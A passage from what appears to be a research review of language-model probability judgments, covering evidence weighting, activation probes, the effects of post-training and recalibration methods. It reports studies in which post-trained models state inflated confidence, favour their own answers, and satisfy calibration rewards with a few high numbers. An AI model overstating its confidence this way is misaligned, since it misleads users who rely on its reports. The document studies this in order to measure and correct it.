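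A model can also make the same error on every run. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's study, about 91% of the error variance in a typical model came from the average error on each question, which all of the model's answers to that question share. If A is this shared variance and B is the variance among repeated answers, averaging N answers leaves

remaining variance = A + B/N

With A = 0.91 and B = 0.09, averaging thirty answers reduces the variance only from 1 to 0.913. The average size of the error fell by a median of 1.7%. If the answers to each question had been independent and right on average, it would have fallen by 74% to 79%.

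Other ways of reducing the error helped little. Raising the temperature to 1.0 made the answers about four times as spread out but changed the error of ten-answer averages by only about 1%. Letting copies of a model see one another's answers and revise reduced their disagreement by 93% but not their shared error. Averaging over five different models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6% but was no better than using the best of the five. Meyer and colleagues found the same problem in trivia, where one model gave nine wrong answers and all three extra samples agreed with four of them.

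Asking for several estimates in one reply isn't a reliable substitute either. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) found that models' errors on problems with a known Bayesian answer were 2.75 percentage points larger when they had to weight their estimates than when they gave the estimates alone.

A model that repeats the same error every time can still have a noisy internal estimate, because the noise can show up as a pattern across problems. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied Qwen3 4B as it added three ten-digit numbers. To write each digit, the model needs the carry from the columns to the right. If those columns contribute 1.51, the carry is 1. Mistakes clustered where the contribution was close to a whole number, such as 0.98 or 1.02, as if the model estimated it with a typical error of 0.05.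 This simple description accounted for 80% of the variation in error rates.

In the misperceived-strength account, an error that recurs each time a model is given the same signal matters as much as one that varies, provided the recurring errors average out across many signals of equal strength. The spread of a model's answers to the same question is therefore a bad measure of the imprecision in the theory, because it misses the recurring errors.

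### Imitation and the frequency of numbers

A model could also acquire the human curve by copying it. Its training text contains many probabilities that people wrote after seeing evidence. If people tended to write 60% when 55% was correct and 85% when 95% was correct, a model that reproduced their answers would overinfer from weak evidence and underinfer from strong evidence, even if its own estimates weren't noisy.

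Models seem to copy some of people's habits in writing probabilities. People often round to multiples of 5 when they don't know or need the exact figure. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) report in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* that the percentages people write also depend on the kind of text. 100 is especially common in news articles, and 50 is more common in books and Reddit comments than in scientific papers. They compared how often each percentage appears in such text with how often six commercial models stated it as their confidence, and found rank correlations from 0.06 to 0.47. These correlations modestly support imitation, but the researchers couldn't confirm that the models had trained on these texts.

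A model might favor some numbers simply because they are common in its training text, even if nobody in that text was judging evidence. Cacioli counted six million whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 in web documents and found that their frequency falls roughly as n^−0.77, so a number ten times as large appears about a sixth as often. If a model favored 50, or 75 for whichever side the evidence supports, this would distort its stated percentages in the ways described earlier.

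Changing the response scale should help to separate these explanations. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2's and Llama 4 Maverick's answers clustered at round numbers on a 0–100 scale, and that other scales changed the pattern. If models prefer certain numbers, the curve in the card task should differ from scale to scale, whereas if they misperceive the strength of the evidence, their answers should imply the same belief on every scale. Jhang found that smaller scales increased models' errors on Bayesian problems, so the comparison needs a control, such as asking on each scale for a probability that requires no inference.

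An explanation based on text frequencies can be compatible with the theory in some cases. A model might learn from its training text how strong evidence usually is, and pull its noisy estimates toward that expectation. The expectation should matter less as the estimates become more precise, whereas a fixed preference for certain numbers should persist.

### The Bayesian sampler

*Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) was an earlier attempt to explain models' probabilities by human-like noise. Zhu and Griffiths asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models for the probabilities of related events, such as cold weather, rain, and both together. The answers broke the rules of probability in much the same way as people's do. When they asked a model about the same event repeatedly, its answers varied most near 50% and least near 0% and 100%, as people's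 also do.

Zhu and Griffiths favored an account from psychology called the Bayesian sampler. It describes a person who imagines a few cases, counts how many include the event, and combines the count with a prior expectation. With eight imagined cases and a prior worth one case for the event and one against, the average answer is

(8 × p + 1) / 10 = 0.8 × p + 0.1

where p is the underlying probability. This has the same form as Enke and Graeber's shrinkage toward 50%, so it can't explain overinference from weak signals, as Augenblick and colleagues' theory can. Zhu and Griffiths also acknowledged that their data didn't distinguish it from a model with random noise and no prior.

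Newer models still give incoherent probabilities, though less often in some tests. Jhang cites a study in which GPT-5 rated two events together as more likely than one of them alone in 18.8% of judgments, compared with 58.5% for people. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) tested a model called Jev by asking separately about each of three labels, exactly one of which applied. Jev's three probabilities added up to 1.14 on average, and to more than 1 on 159 of 160 items. Either shrinkage toward 50% or a general tendency to say yes would produce totals above 1.

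### Human predictions to test on models

No published study appears to have tested language models for the patterns predicted by the link between misweighted evidence and imprecision in people. One prediction is that the weight on a signal falls faster with the signal's strength where judgments are noisier. Researchers could measure how much a model's log-odds vary across rewordings of the same card question, then check whether decks with more variation also produce weights further from 1. Comparing rewordings of one question avoids a problem in the human data, where a person who gives the same answer to every question appears to have highly variable weights, but it would miss any error that all the rewordings share.

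An experimenter could also test the effect of practice, since people's errors shrank over the rounds of the card experiment. This would mean adding solved examples to the prompt and checking whether the weights move toward 1 for both weak and strong signals. The examples would have to cover a fixed range of strengths, because they could also change how strong the model expects a typical signal to be. If the model does learn this expectation from the examples, a second set with only strong cards should raise the switching point.

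An experiment in the March 2023 version of Augenblick and colleagues' paper could be adapted to test a model without asking it for a probability. Participants could buy up to three cards before guessing. One card cost $0.50, two cost $1.50 and three cost $3. People bought too many cards when the cards were weak evidence and too few when they were strong. The best choice was to buy none when the cards' precision was below 57% and three when it was from 67% to 75%. A model could be given the same choices and told to maximize its expected earnings. A habit of writing "75%" couldn't lead it to buy too many weak cards and too few strong ones, but misjudging how much information several cards provide together could contribute to that pattern, as it probably did in people.

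## Evidence strength inside a model compared with what the model states

Suppose a model answers 90% after the strong card, when the correct answer is 95.3%. Its computation may have arrived at too low a strength for the card (misperceiving), or it may have arrived at about the right strength, only part of which was reflected in the written number (misreporting). Both errors produce the same answer and the same weight on the signal.

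A model's activations can help show whether it makes these errors because it misperceives the strength of the evidence. Suppose a linear probe, trained on some card questions, could read S accurately from the activations on new ones, while the model's answers still overstated the strength of weak cards and understated that of strong cards. Then a poor estimate of S could not be the whole cause. If misperception is the cause, the probe should also do badly, and its errors should match the model's. The model should revise too much after the decks whose strength the probe overestimates.

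Fitting a probe by least squares shrinks its readings toward the average. If the probe explains a share R² of the variation in signal strength, its average reading rises by only about R² for each unit of true strength. A probe with an R² of 0.55 would therefore overstate weak signals and understate strong ones, whatever the model had computed. It is safer to compare how well the probe's readings and the model's answers each separate weak signals from strong ones than to compare their averages.

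Nobody appears to have run this test on the card task. The closest studies looked for the quality of clinical evidence, a model's chance of answering correctly, and beliefs about an opponent in a game.

### Grades of clinical evidence

Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, tested whether 22 open-weight models internally represent how well the evidence supports a medical claim. The test used 20,611 claims, with evidence graded from "very low" to "high". Tayebi Arasteh used a linear probe to predict each grade from the model's activations at the last token of the claim, and separately prompted the model to state the grade.

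The probe's median AUROC was 71.8%. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen claim with a given grade gets a higher score for that grade than a randomly chosen claim without it, so 50% is no better than guessing. The grades the models named were right 22% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing, and including eight solved examples in the prompt didn't help.

The probe picked the right grade 47% of the time, but this overstates its advantage. Of the 3,093 test claims, 1,501 had the grade "low", so answering "low" every time would have been right 49% of the time. Unlike the models, the probe could learn from its training claims how common each grade was. Rank correlation with the true grade is a fairer comparison, and it still favors the probe, at 0.34 compared with −0.03 for the grades the models named.

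The grades were hard for a model to determine. About 96% came from a database of clinical trials, where the grade depended on how a trial's risk of bias compared with that of the other trials in the collection, and no model could determine the cut-offs. A model that recognized strong evidence could still have ranked the claims roughly correctly, but these models did not.

More seriously, the probe may not have detected evidence strength at all. A simple classifier that used only the words and letter sequences in each claim had an AUROC of 78.9%, higher than the probe's in any model. Adding the activations to this classifier didn't improve it for any model. After Tayebi Arasteh controlled for the word classifier's score, the probe's rank correlation with the true grade fell to 0.11 and was not significant in any model. However, the probe beat a classifier based on length, hedging and word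 frequency by 11 points, so it picked up more than those features.

It also failed to carry over to new material. The claims came with grades from three rating systems, and a probe trained on two of them scored 52.0% on the third, no better than with shuffled labels. On medical topics left out of its training, it scored 58.0%, ranging from 39% for excessive alcohol use to 100% for cardiovascular disease. The scores were highest where a topic's claims shared a single source, so the probe may have detected the source.

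A similar problem affects the finding that evidence strength and truth have separate directions in the activations. The test used two grades whose claims came largely from different sources, and the probe separated those grades almost perfectly. Shifting activations along the grade direction also changed the models' stated certainty no more than shifting them in a random direction did.

The study has several limits. Six of the 22 models gave no usable grades without examples, and other prompts or a little training might have produced better grades from the rest. Combining three rating systems into one scale required judgment. The study covered only open-weight models, and its probes were linear and used only one position in the text.

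The wording of the claims therefore contained clues to their grades that the models' answers did not reflect. This alone is not misreporting, because a model must have estimated the strength of the evidence to misreport it.

### Accuracy and stated confidence

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for a different quantity, a model's chance of answering correctly. They had three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answer each question 50 times and used the share of right answers as the model's true chance of success. They used separate prompts to get the answer and the model's confidence that it could answer.

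In Qwen2.5 7B, a linear probe explained up to 55% of the variation in accuracy on new questions, and another explained up to 85% of the variation in stated confidence. The two probes used nearly perpendicular directions, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 in every layer (1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones).

Two directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually close to perpendicular, so Miao and Ungar also compared a set of ten directions for accuracy with a set of ten for confidence. The sets overlapped barely more than random ones. After they removed the ten accuracy directions, the confidence probe kept at least 96% of its explanatory power.

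They conclude that the model has the information it needs but fails to use it when stating its confidence. The geometry supports this less than it seems to, because probes for stated confidence and accuracy should rely on different directions whenever the two have little to do with each other, whatever the reason. The accuracy probe is better evidence, although it had thousands of dimensions from which to learn what makes a question hard.

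Pushing Llama 3.1 8B's activations one way along the direction specific to stated confidence raised its average stated confidence on math problems from 45% to 86%, and pushing them the other way lowered it to 18%. To improve calibration, Miao and Ungar used the accuracy probe to estimate the model's chance of success on each problem. They then pushed the activations by the amount that had produced that level of stated confidence in earlier trials.

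| Model | Calibration error before steering | After steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.9 points | 3.7 points |
| Mistral 7B | 35.1 points | 3.3 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 36.0 points | 10.7 points |

These are large improvements, but the method in effect copies the probe's estimate into the model's answer, so researchers could get much the same figure by printing the estimate directly. The result shows that a trained probe can find useful information about accuracy, but it doesn't show that the model would use that information unaided.

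Token probabilities did far worse on the same problems, with errors of 68 to 75 points. The models wrote out a solution before the final answer, and that text may have made the answer almost certain to come next, whether or not it was correct.

Miao and Ungar also report that solving a problem interferes with judging confidence, which they call reasoning contamination. When they prompted a model to do both, the confidence and accuracy directions became opposed, with a cosine similarity as low as −0.63. But they told the model to give its confidence first and recorded the activations before it had written anything, so the change must come from the instructions rather than from written reasoning.

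Other evidence suggests that stated confidence draws on information inside the model, not only on a habit of writing certain numbers. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026) traced where the number comes from by altering and blocking activations. Information about confidence first appeared around the answer. The model stored it at the first position after the answer and retrieved it when writing the number. This stored information also explained variation in stated confidence that token probabilities did not.

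This result is hard to reconcile with pure misreporting, in which the stated number is unconnected to any assessment of the answer. The model does assess its answer, though possibly poorly. The two studies also measured confidence at different times. Miao and Ungar's confidence-only prompt came before the model had an answer to assess, which may partly explain why they found so little connection between stated confidence and accuracy.

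### Beliefs during games

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* is closer to the card task because its signals have known strengths. In one of its games, the opponent is one of two types, and the prompt gives the probability that each type takes each action. If one type plays A 70% of the time and the other 40%, seeing A is a signal of strength ln(0.7/0.4), or 0.56.

Linear probes recovered hidden facts about the games better than the models' own reports in four of five comparisons. The exception was a secret word, for which the researchers had to use a cruder kind of probe. Early in a game, the beliefs decoded by the probes also followed Bayes' rule more closely than the reported beliefs, as measured by the correlation between actual and correct revisions. That advantage faded, and by round 10 the correlation for the decoded beliefs had fallen to less than half its starting value.

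The comparison favors the probes in two ways. For questions with a fixed set of answers, such as the opponent's type, the reported belief was a token probability, which can be near 1 even when the underlying belief is only slightly above 50%. The probes were also trained to give accurate probabilities, using about 2,600 games with the right answers. This training may partly explain why their revisions were the right size.

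The researchers report one slope per round, which combines strong and weak signals. Sorting the revisions by the strength of the opponent's action would directly test for misperceived strength by showing whether the models overinfer from weak actions and underinfer from strong ones, and whether their internal beliefs have the same error.

### What post-training changes

Developers first train a language model to predict text. They then turn this base model into an assistant through post-training. This usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example conversations, and continues with stages that reward preferred or correct answers.

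Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared six base models with their post-trained versions. The models judged whether German texts were by a human or an AI, and the prompt stated that either 20% or 80% of the texts were by an AI. Changing this base rate should shift the log-odds of every answer by

ln(0.8/0.2) − ln(0.2/0.8) = ln 16 = 2.77

The base models shifted by 0.18 to 1.40, or 6% to 51% of the correct amount. After post-training, five of the six shifted by 3.67 to 10.93, or 1.3 to 3.9 times the correct amount. The sixth, OLMo 3 Think, still shifted too little.

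The excess depended on wording. When the sentence gave the human share first, Gemma 3 4B's shift fell from 10.65 to 5.61, still double the correct amount. These figures come from the token probabilities of "human" and "AI", so a tendency to commit to the more likely answer could also inflate them.

Post-training made the log-odds more extreme in general. Their typical spread among texts of the same kind was 0.21 to 0.53 in the base models and 0.61 to 2.89 in the post-trained models. Relative to this spread, the base rate gained influence in five families, but for OLMo 2 the gain disappeared with the other wording. Much of the apparent overuse of the base rate may therefore be a change of scale that affects all evidence.

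Rescaling a model's log-odds could hide the pattern that Augenblick and colleagues found in people. On their curve, perceived strength is k × S^β. Doubling every log-odds doubles k and leaves β unchanged, but it multiplies the switching point by 2^(1/(1−β)), or about 18 when β is 0.76. The switching point would move from a strength of 0.58 to about 10, which corresponds to a probability above 99.99%. A model could then overinfer from every card in the experiment while judging strength just as imprecisely as people do. Halving the log-odds would move the switching point to about 0.03, and the model would underinfer from nearly every card. This makes β a better basis than the switching point for comparing a base model with its post-trained version.

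Laubrock also found a case where models' answers did not reflect information that probes could read. When the models judged negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China," probes separated true statements from false ones perfectly in every base model. But the Apertus base model's answers ranked the false statements above the true ones, and the OLMo 2 base model's answers separated them only weakly. Supervised fine-tuning corrected this completely in Apertus and mostly in OLMo 2, so post-training can make answers reflect a model's internal information more accurately as well as less.

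A little training can make a model's answers better or worse. Laubrock added about 2,000 correctly labeled news articles to the fine-tuning data of OLMo 2. The model's answers then identified AI authorship well in newspaper and textbook passages, but they became worse than chance on short chat messages, where the clues that had worked for news suggested the wrong answer.

### Whether preferences reward a confident tone

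Training on human preferences could raise stated confidence without changing how a model weighs evidence. People compare pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model to predict which one people will prefer. The language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. People who can't check the answers may prefer the one that sounds surer, and the language model would then learn to sound sure whether or not it is right.

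The idea dates from the first chat models. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites an OpenAI report in which instruction tuning and training on human feedback worsened calibration even as accuracy improved. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) lists studies from 2023 onward in which training on human feedback altered stated confidence, though the models in the earliest of these studies are now obsolete.

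In a newer comparison, *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* measured calibration error in two ways on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. One used the token probabilities of the four options, and the other used percentages the researchers requested for each option in turn.

| Model | Token probabilities, base | Token probabilities, post-trained | Stated percentage, base | Stated percentage, post-trained |
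|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.6 | 16.7 | 34.8 | 51.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.7 | 10.9 | 17.3 | 41.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 4.3 | 24.2 | 45.4 | 65.4 |
| Qwen3 30B | 4.0 | 13.7 | 40.4 | 67.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6.2 | 42.1 | 45.6 | 71.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.3 | 24.5 | 52.1 | 67.7 |

Post-training increased the error on both measures in every model. Since only one option in four is right, a model that stated 100% for every option would have an error of 75 points, and Gemma 3 4B's error was close to that. But the base models' stated percentages were already far worse than their token probabilities, so post-training can't be the only cause of poor stated confidence.

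In the same study, post-trained models stated more confidence in answers presented as their own. The increase averaged about 18 points and ranged from 1.5 points in Llama 3.1 70B to 35 points in Qwen3 30B. A noisy estimate of the evidence for an answer can't explain the increase, because only the answer's apparent author changed.

None of this isolates the effect of human preferences, because the post-trained models had been through several kinds of training. The most direct evidence for a confident-tone effect comes from reward models. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* cites a 2025 study by Leng and colleagues, which found that reward models often favor highly confident responses whether or not they are correct. It also cites Xiao and colleagues, who attribute overconfidence to "preference collapse", in which a model trained on preferences neglects alternative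 answers that may be right.

Some developers release a copy of the model after each training stage, and Laubrock used these copies to see when models got worse at recognizing AI text. Most of the decline came during supervised fine-tuning. The later preference stages usually added little, but one line of OLMo 3 got worse on chat messages at the preference stage. However, Laubrock measured how well the answers distinguish the texts, not how confident they sound, and did not trace the overuse of the base rate to a particular stage.

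Ordinary scoring could also encourage overconfidence. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* points out that most benchmarks give zero for both "I don't know" and a wrong answer, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. This rewards definite answers, though it doesn't directly reward stating a high probability.

Post-training can instead reward honest probabilities. *CALIBER* (2026) trains models with 7 and 30 billion parameters to state their confidence before and after reasoning. It penalizes the squared difference between each stated confidence and a target based on whether answers were right. When the target is the outcome itself, this penalty is the Brier score.

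A preference for a confident tone could explain only half of the human pattern, because it would raise the stated probability of the favored deck after both weak and strong cards. This would produce overinference from weak signals but reduce underinference from strong ones. Testing the released copies of one model on the card task would show whether post-training changes β or only the overall level of confidence, and at which stage.

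### What a linear probe can prove

A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about a quantity in a simple form, but not that the model computed the quantity. In the card task, S is a difference between two logarithms, and models represent numbers on a roughly logarithmic scale. A linear probe could therefore do the subtraction itself, even if the model never compared the two decks.

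One control is to train the same kind of probe on the raw information in the prompt. In the strategic games, such a probe stayed near chance on the opponent's type, so the model must have done some of the computation needed to identify it. In the card task, a probe given the logarithms of the card counts would succeed perfectly, so the task is poorly suited to showing an internal estimate by probing alone. A task in which the strength of the evidence is not a simple sum of its parts would be more suitable.

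A probe's results also depend on its training examples. When Laubrock trained a probe on simple statements about cities and applied it to negated ones, it reversed true and false in the OLMo 2 and Apertus base models. The probe had learned to detect whether a city and a country belong together, but a matching pair makes a negated statement false. A probe trained on the negated statements classified them perfectly. Either probe could have been mistaken for a measure of what the model represents as true.

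Even information that a model has computed may not affect its answer. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* argues that linear information is at least easy for the network to access, because each part that reads the activations begins with a linear operation. The models still used it poorly. Choosing the best action for the belief that the probe recovered would have increased their expected payoff in about 95% of games. When the researchers pushed the activations toward a different belief about the opponent's strategy, the models' play shifted in the direction that belief implied in around 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance.

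Interventions like this are better evidence than probes that a model uses the information, but a push can change the answer by a route the model doesn't normally use. A weak effect may mean the probe found only part of the relevant information. A failed probe is also inconclusive, since the information could be at another position or in a nonlinear form.

For the card task, an experimenter could copy the activations at a single layer and position from a prompt with a strong card into a prompt with a weak one. If those activations contain the estimate the model uses, the stated probability should rise from its usual answer for the weak card to its usual answer for the strong one. The experimenter could then ask for a bet instead of a percentage. An error in the percentage but not in the bet would suggest that the model misreported its estimate, while an error of the same size in both would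 suggest that it misjudged the card.

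## How evaluators should read a model's stated confidence

An overall calibration score can miss opposite errors on weak and strong evidence, just as it can on easy and hard questions. Suppose a model states 75% confidence in every answer, and is right 55% of the time when the evidence is weak and 95% of the time when it is strong. If both kinds of evidence are equally common, the model's signed overconfidence and expected calibration error (ECE) are both zero, even though it is 20 points overconfident on weak evidence and 20 points underconfident on strong evidence.

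The overall figure also depends on the mix of questions. If 80% of them had weak evidence, accuracy would fall to 63% and the same model would look 12 points overconfident. If only 20% did, accuracy would rise to 87% and it would look 12 points underconfident.

*Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) simulated 100,000 questions with ten answers each. An estimator that always stated 50% had an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero. Another estimator based its confidence only on the actual difficulty of each question, so it gave right and wrong answers to the same question equal confidence. Its ECE was still only 1 point, and its AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones was 83%.

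### Signed error and weight at each evidence level

Evaluators can avoid this problem by reporting two figures for each level of evidence: the weight on the signal, and the signed error, which for signals of known strength is the mean stated probability of the favored answer minus the correct posterior. The mean log-odds of the stated probability, less the log-odds of the prior, gives the implied strength for the weight. If the model's two kinds of question were signals with precisions of 55% and 95%, the results would be:

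| Evidence | Correct | Stated | Signed error | True S | Implied S | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 55% | 75% | +20 points | 0.20 | 1.10 | 5.5 |
| Strong | 95% | 75% | −20 points | 2.94 | 1.10 | 0.37 |

The weight measures how badly the model misjudges the evidence, and the signed error shows whether the mistake is large enough to matter to anyone using the answer.

Observed accuracy is a poor substitute for a known S when evidence is weak. If a model gets 55% of 2,500 questions right, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 53% to 57%. If the model always states 75%, its weight could then be anywhere from 3.9 to 9.1. On ordinary questions, reporting only the signed error at each level of difficulty is safer. A single stated confidence of 100% makes the mean log-odds infinite, so evaluators should use the median and report how often the model states 100%.

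### Reasoning models with a few favorite numbers

A model trained to reduce its overall error can still behave much like one that always states 75% confidence. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports results from three small reasoning models, Qwen3 8B, Gemma 4 E2B and OLMo 3 7B, with ten responses sampled per question. Fewer than 5% of the responses stated confidence below 50%, and stated confidence clustered at a few high values even when the answer was wrong.

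Qwen3 8B was trained with a reward for right answers and a penalty equal to the squared error in its confidence. Its expected calibration error (ECE) fell, but its AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, did not improve. The trained model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on the math benchmark MinervaMath than on Math500, while its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower.

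Wang and colleagues explain this by the way reinforcement learning works. A model learns only from the confidence values it actually produces, and for each value

push toward a value = how often the model states it × (its expected reward − the average reward)

Suppose an answer has a 40% chance of being right, and the model states 95% in 99 out of 100 responses and 40% in the other. The push toward 40% is then about 0.003. If the model stated each number in half of its responses, the push would be 0.076, about 25 times as large.

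One way to improve a model's stated confidence is to fine-tune it on a wide range of confidence values before reinforcement learning. The model's success rate on each question is estimated from 50 attempts, and the confidence target for each attempt is halfway between that rate and the attempt's own result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). With a success rate of 60%, right answers get a target of 80% and wrong ones 30%. Across 16 benchmarks and five training methods, this improved both calibration and how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

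### Stated confidence as a signal

A model's stated confidence is itself evidence about whether its answer is right, and it has a strength like any other signal. Take a model with these invented figures: it states 90% or more on 95% of its right answers and on 88% of its wrong ones. The likelihood ratio of such a report is

0.95 / 0.88 = 1.08

which is a strength of about 0.08. If the model usually gets 60% of similar questions right, a report of 90% or more raises the chance that this answer is right only to about 62%. Someone who takes a stated 90% at face value moves from 60% to 90%, a weight of about 23 on the signal.

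A report below 90% is much more informative. Its likelihood ratio is 0.05/0.12, or 0.42, which lowers the chance that the answer is correct from 60% to 38%. But the model reports confidence that low on only about 8% of questions.

The invented model's AUROC would be 53.5%, and some real models are no better. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) asked four models to rate their confidence in answers to multiple-choice factual questions. The AUROC ranged from 53% for Gemma 3 27B to 60% for Qwen 80B. The ratings did little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but they helped predict which questions a model would decline to answer, even after the researchers accounted for its token probabilities.

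Other confidence reports are stronger evidence. Kim and Kang found an average AUROC of 70% for stated confidence across five small models and four sets of short-answer questions. After Cacioli trained Gemma 3 4B to base its confidence on repeated answers, a stated 95% had a likelihood ratio of about 3.4, estimated from how often the model was right at each confidence level. That would raise a 60% chance of being right to 84%. Evaluators have to measure the ratio for each model and task because they can't infer it from the stated confidence alone.

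### How people read a model's confidence

Whether people overinfer from a model's confidence depends on how informative that confidence is. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people saw models' explanations but no percentages, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. On multiple-choice questions they mostly overestimated the models' accuracy. Their estimates distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 59% to 60%, compared with 75% to 78% for confidence taken from token probabilities.

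Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Phrases such as "I am not sure" lowered their confidence. When the researchers kept only the responses to explanations whose wording matched the model's token-based confidence, people's estimates improved on both calibration and AUROC. The questions were chosen to cover all levels of model confidence, so they were harder for the models than a typical set. Participants may have overestimated the models' accuracy partly because they expected easier questions.

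Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, showed people actual percentages. In each of 50 rounds, 200 participants saw an AI's judgment about colored dots with its stated confidence, decided whether the AI was right, and then learned the answer. Li and Steyvers fitted a model to these decisions and estimated how participants read the percentages before any feedback:

log-odds of perceived accuracy = 0.60 + 0.69 × log-odds of stated confidence

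On this formula, people read a stated 30% as about 50%, 50% as 65%, 70% as 77%, and 90% as 89%, on average. The readings of 50% and 70% resemble overinference from weak evidence. But someone who overinferred from weak evidence would have read 30% as lower than 30%, so the higher reading suggests a general trust in the AI. The slope varied widely between people (standard deviation 1.8).

In this experiment, those first readings were too cautious. The researchers generated the confidence reports so that they separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly, and in the standard condition the AI was right about 96% of the time when its stated confidence was 60%. The same readings would be severe overinference if the reports came from the invented model above.

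Feedback helped people correct for the AI's overconfidence and underconfidence. By the last ten rounds, they judged the AI correctly 86% to 88% of the time in three of the four conditions. In the fourth, where the AI was less accurate when it was more confident, 44% of participants never learned to interpret its confidence correctly.

Outside the laboratory, people often don't find out whether an answer was right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that participants relied on a language model's advice 83% of the time from the first trial in one experiment, and that they relied on it less only after they got feedback about the true answers. Even with feedback, people may learn slowly. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants revised their beliefs about an AI's accuracy only about half as much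 as Bayes' rule required.

People also don't seem to give an AI's recommendation a fixed strength. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (*Learning from an Unknown DGP*, 2026) asked 377 people how likely it was that the person in a photograph was over 21, then showed them an AI's verdict with no stated confidence. A signal of fixed strength moves an estimate most when the estimate starts near the middle of the scale. The participants' estimates moved most when the verdict contradicted a belief close to 0% or 100%, and barely moved when it confirmed one. The paper also cites a study of radiologists who gave AI advice too little weight, so overinference is not universal.

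### Recalibration

Evaluators can correct a model's stated confidence using its accuracy on earlier questions. Isotonic regression does this by replacing each stated level with the share of answers that were right at that level. It assumes that accuracy never falls as confidence rises, so if a higher level has a lower share than the level below it, the method merges the two and uses their combined share. Suppose a model states 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% equally often, and is right 40%, 55%, 50% and 65% of the time. Isotonic regression turns those levels into 40%, 52.5%, 52.5% and 65%.

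Kumaran and colleagues fitted such a map for each of their four models on 1,000 questions and applied it to another 1,000 from the same dataset. In their summary, calibration error fell from 16–27 points to 0.5–3.2 points, although their detailed figure for GPT-4o is even lower.

| Model | Error before | Error after | AUROC before recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 24.1 points | 1.8 points | 53% |
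| GPT-4o | 26.6 points | 0.1 points | 55% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 15.9 points | 3.2 points | 56% |
| Qwen 80B | 18.7 points | 0.5 points | 60% |

The improvement is large but less useful than it looks. GPT-4o got 64% of the questions right, so a program that printed "64%" beside every answer would also have had a calibration error near zero. Isotonic regression can't separate answers that received the same stated confidence, and because the AUROC is so low, most of the corrected figures must be fairly close to the model's average accuracy.

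Results elsewhere are more mixed. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026), isotonic regression reduced the error of stated confidence on most of seven datasets, but on one it left errors of 16 and 17 points for two of the three models. It sometimes slightly increased errors that were already small.

Isotonic regression also depends on the mix of evidence in the questions used to fit it. For the model that always states 75%, fitting on equal numbers of weak and strong items leaves 75% unchanged. Fitting on weak items alone lowers it to 55%, which is 40 points too low for strong items.

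Platt scaling is a more rigid method, which fits two numbers, a and b:

corrected log-odds = a × stated log-odds + b

The correction assumes a straight line in log-odds, and it fails on a new task if the slope or intercept changes. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026), the slope was positive for all 22 combinations of model and task, so the correction never changed the order of the answers. Neither method needs much data to help. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) reports substantial improvements on math questions with only 50 examples, though it took confidence from token probabilities, not from the model's stated confidence.

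A third possibility is to invert the curve that Augenblick and colleagues fitted to people's answers. If a stated probability implies a strength Ŝ, the estimated true strength is

S = (Ŝ/k)^(1/β)

With the values from the first card experiment, k = 0.88 and β = 0.76, a stated 55% becomes 53.6% and a stated 90% becomes 96.6%. This adjustment would correct the stated confidence of a model that made the same errors as people. But if a model is right only 65% of the time when it states 90%, the adjustment would increase its error by raising the 90% to 97%.

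Inversion assumes that the observer knows which answer the evidence favors, that the errors follow a power curve, and that k and β stay the same on the new task. The last assumption fails even for people. With the values from the basketball experiment, k = 0.40 and β = 0.41, inversion turns a stated 90% into virtual certainty. If a model's answers don't depend on the strength of the evidence, β is zero and inversion is impossible.

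Inverting the curve can also mislead a reader even when k and β are correct. The curve gives the average perceived strength for a known true strength, but a reader has one report and wants to know the true strength behind it. In the log-normal version of the theory, the observer has already pulled a noisy estimate toward the expected strength. If that expectation is accurate, the report is already the best guess, and inverting the curve undoes the correction. Inversion works better on averages of many independent judgments about equally strong signals. Isotonic regression estimates the chance of being right given the report, which is what a reader wants to know, but only when the mix of evidence is similar to the one it was fitted on.

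### Wording and context

A correction fitted with one prompt may not work with another. Xia and colleagues measured how much confidence varied across prompts with the same meaning. The average standard deviation was about 9 points when they reworded the request for confidence, and 1.4 points when they reworded the request for an answer.

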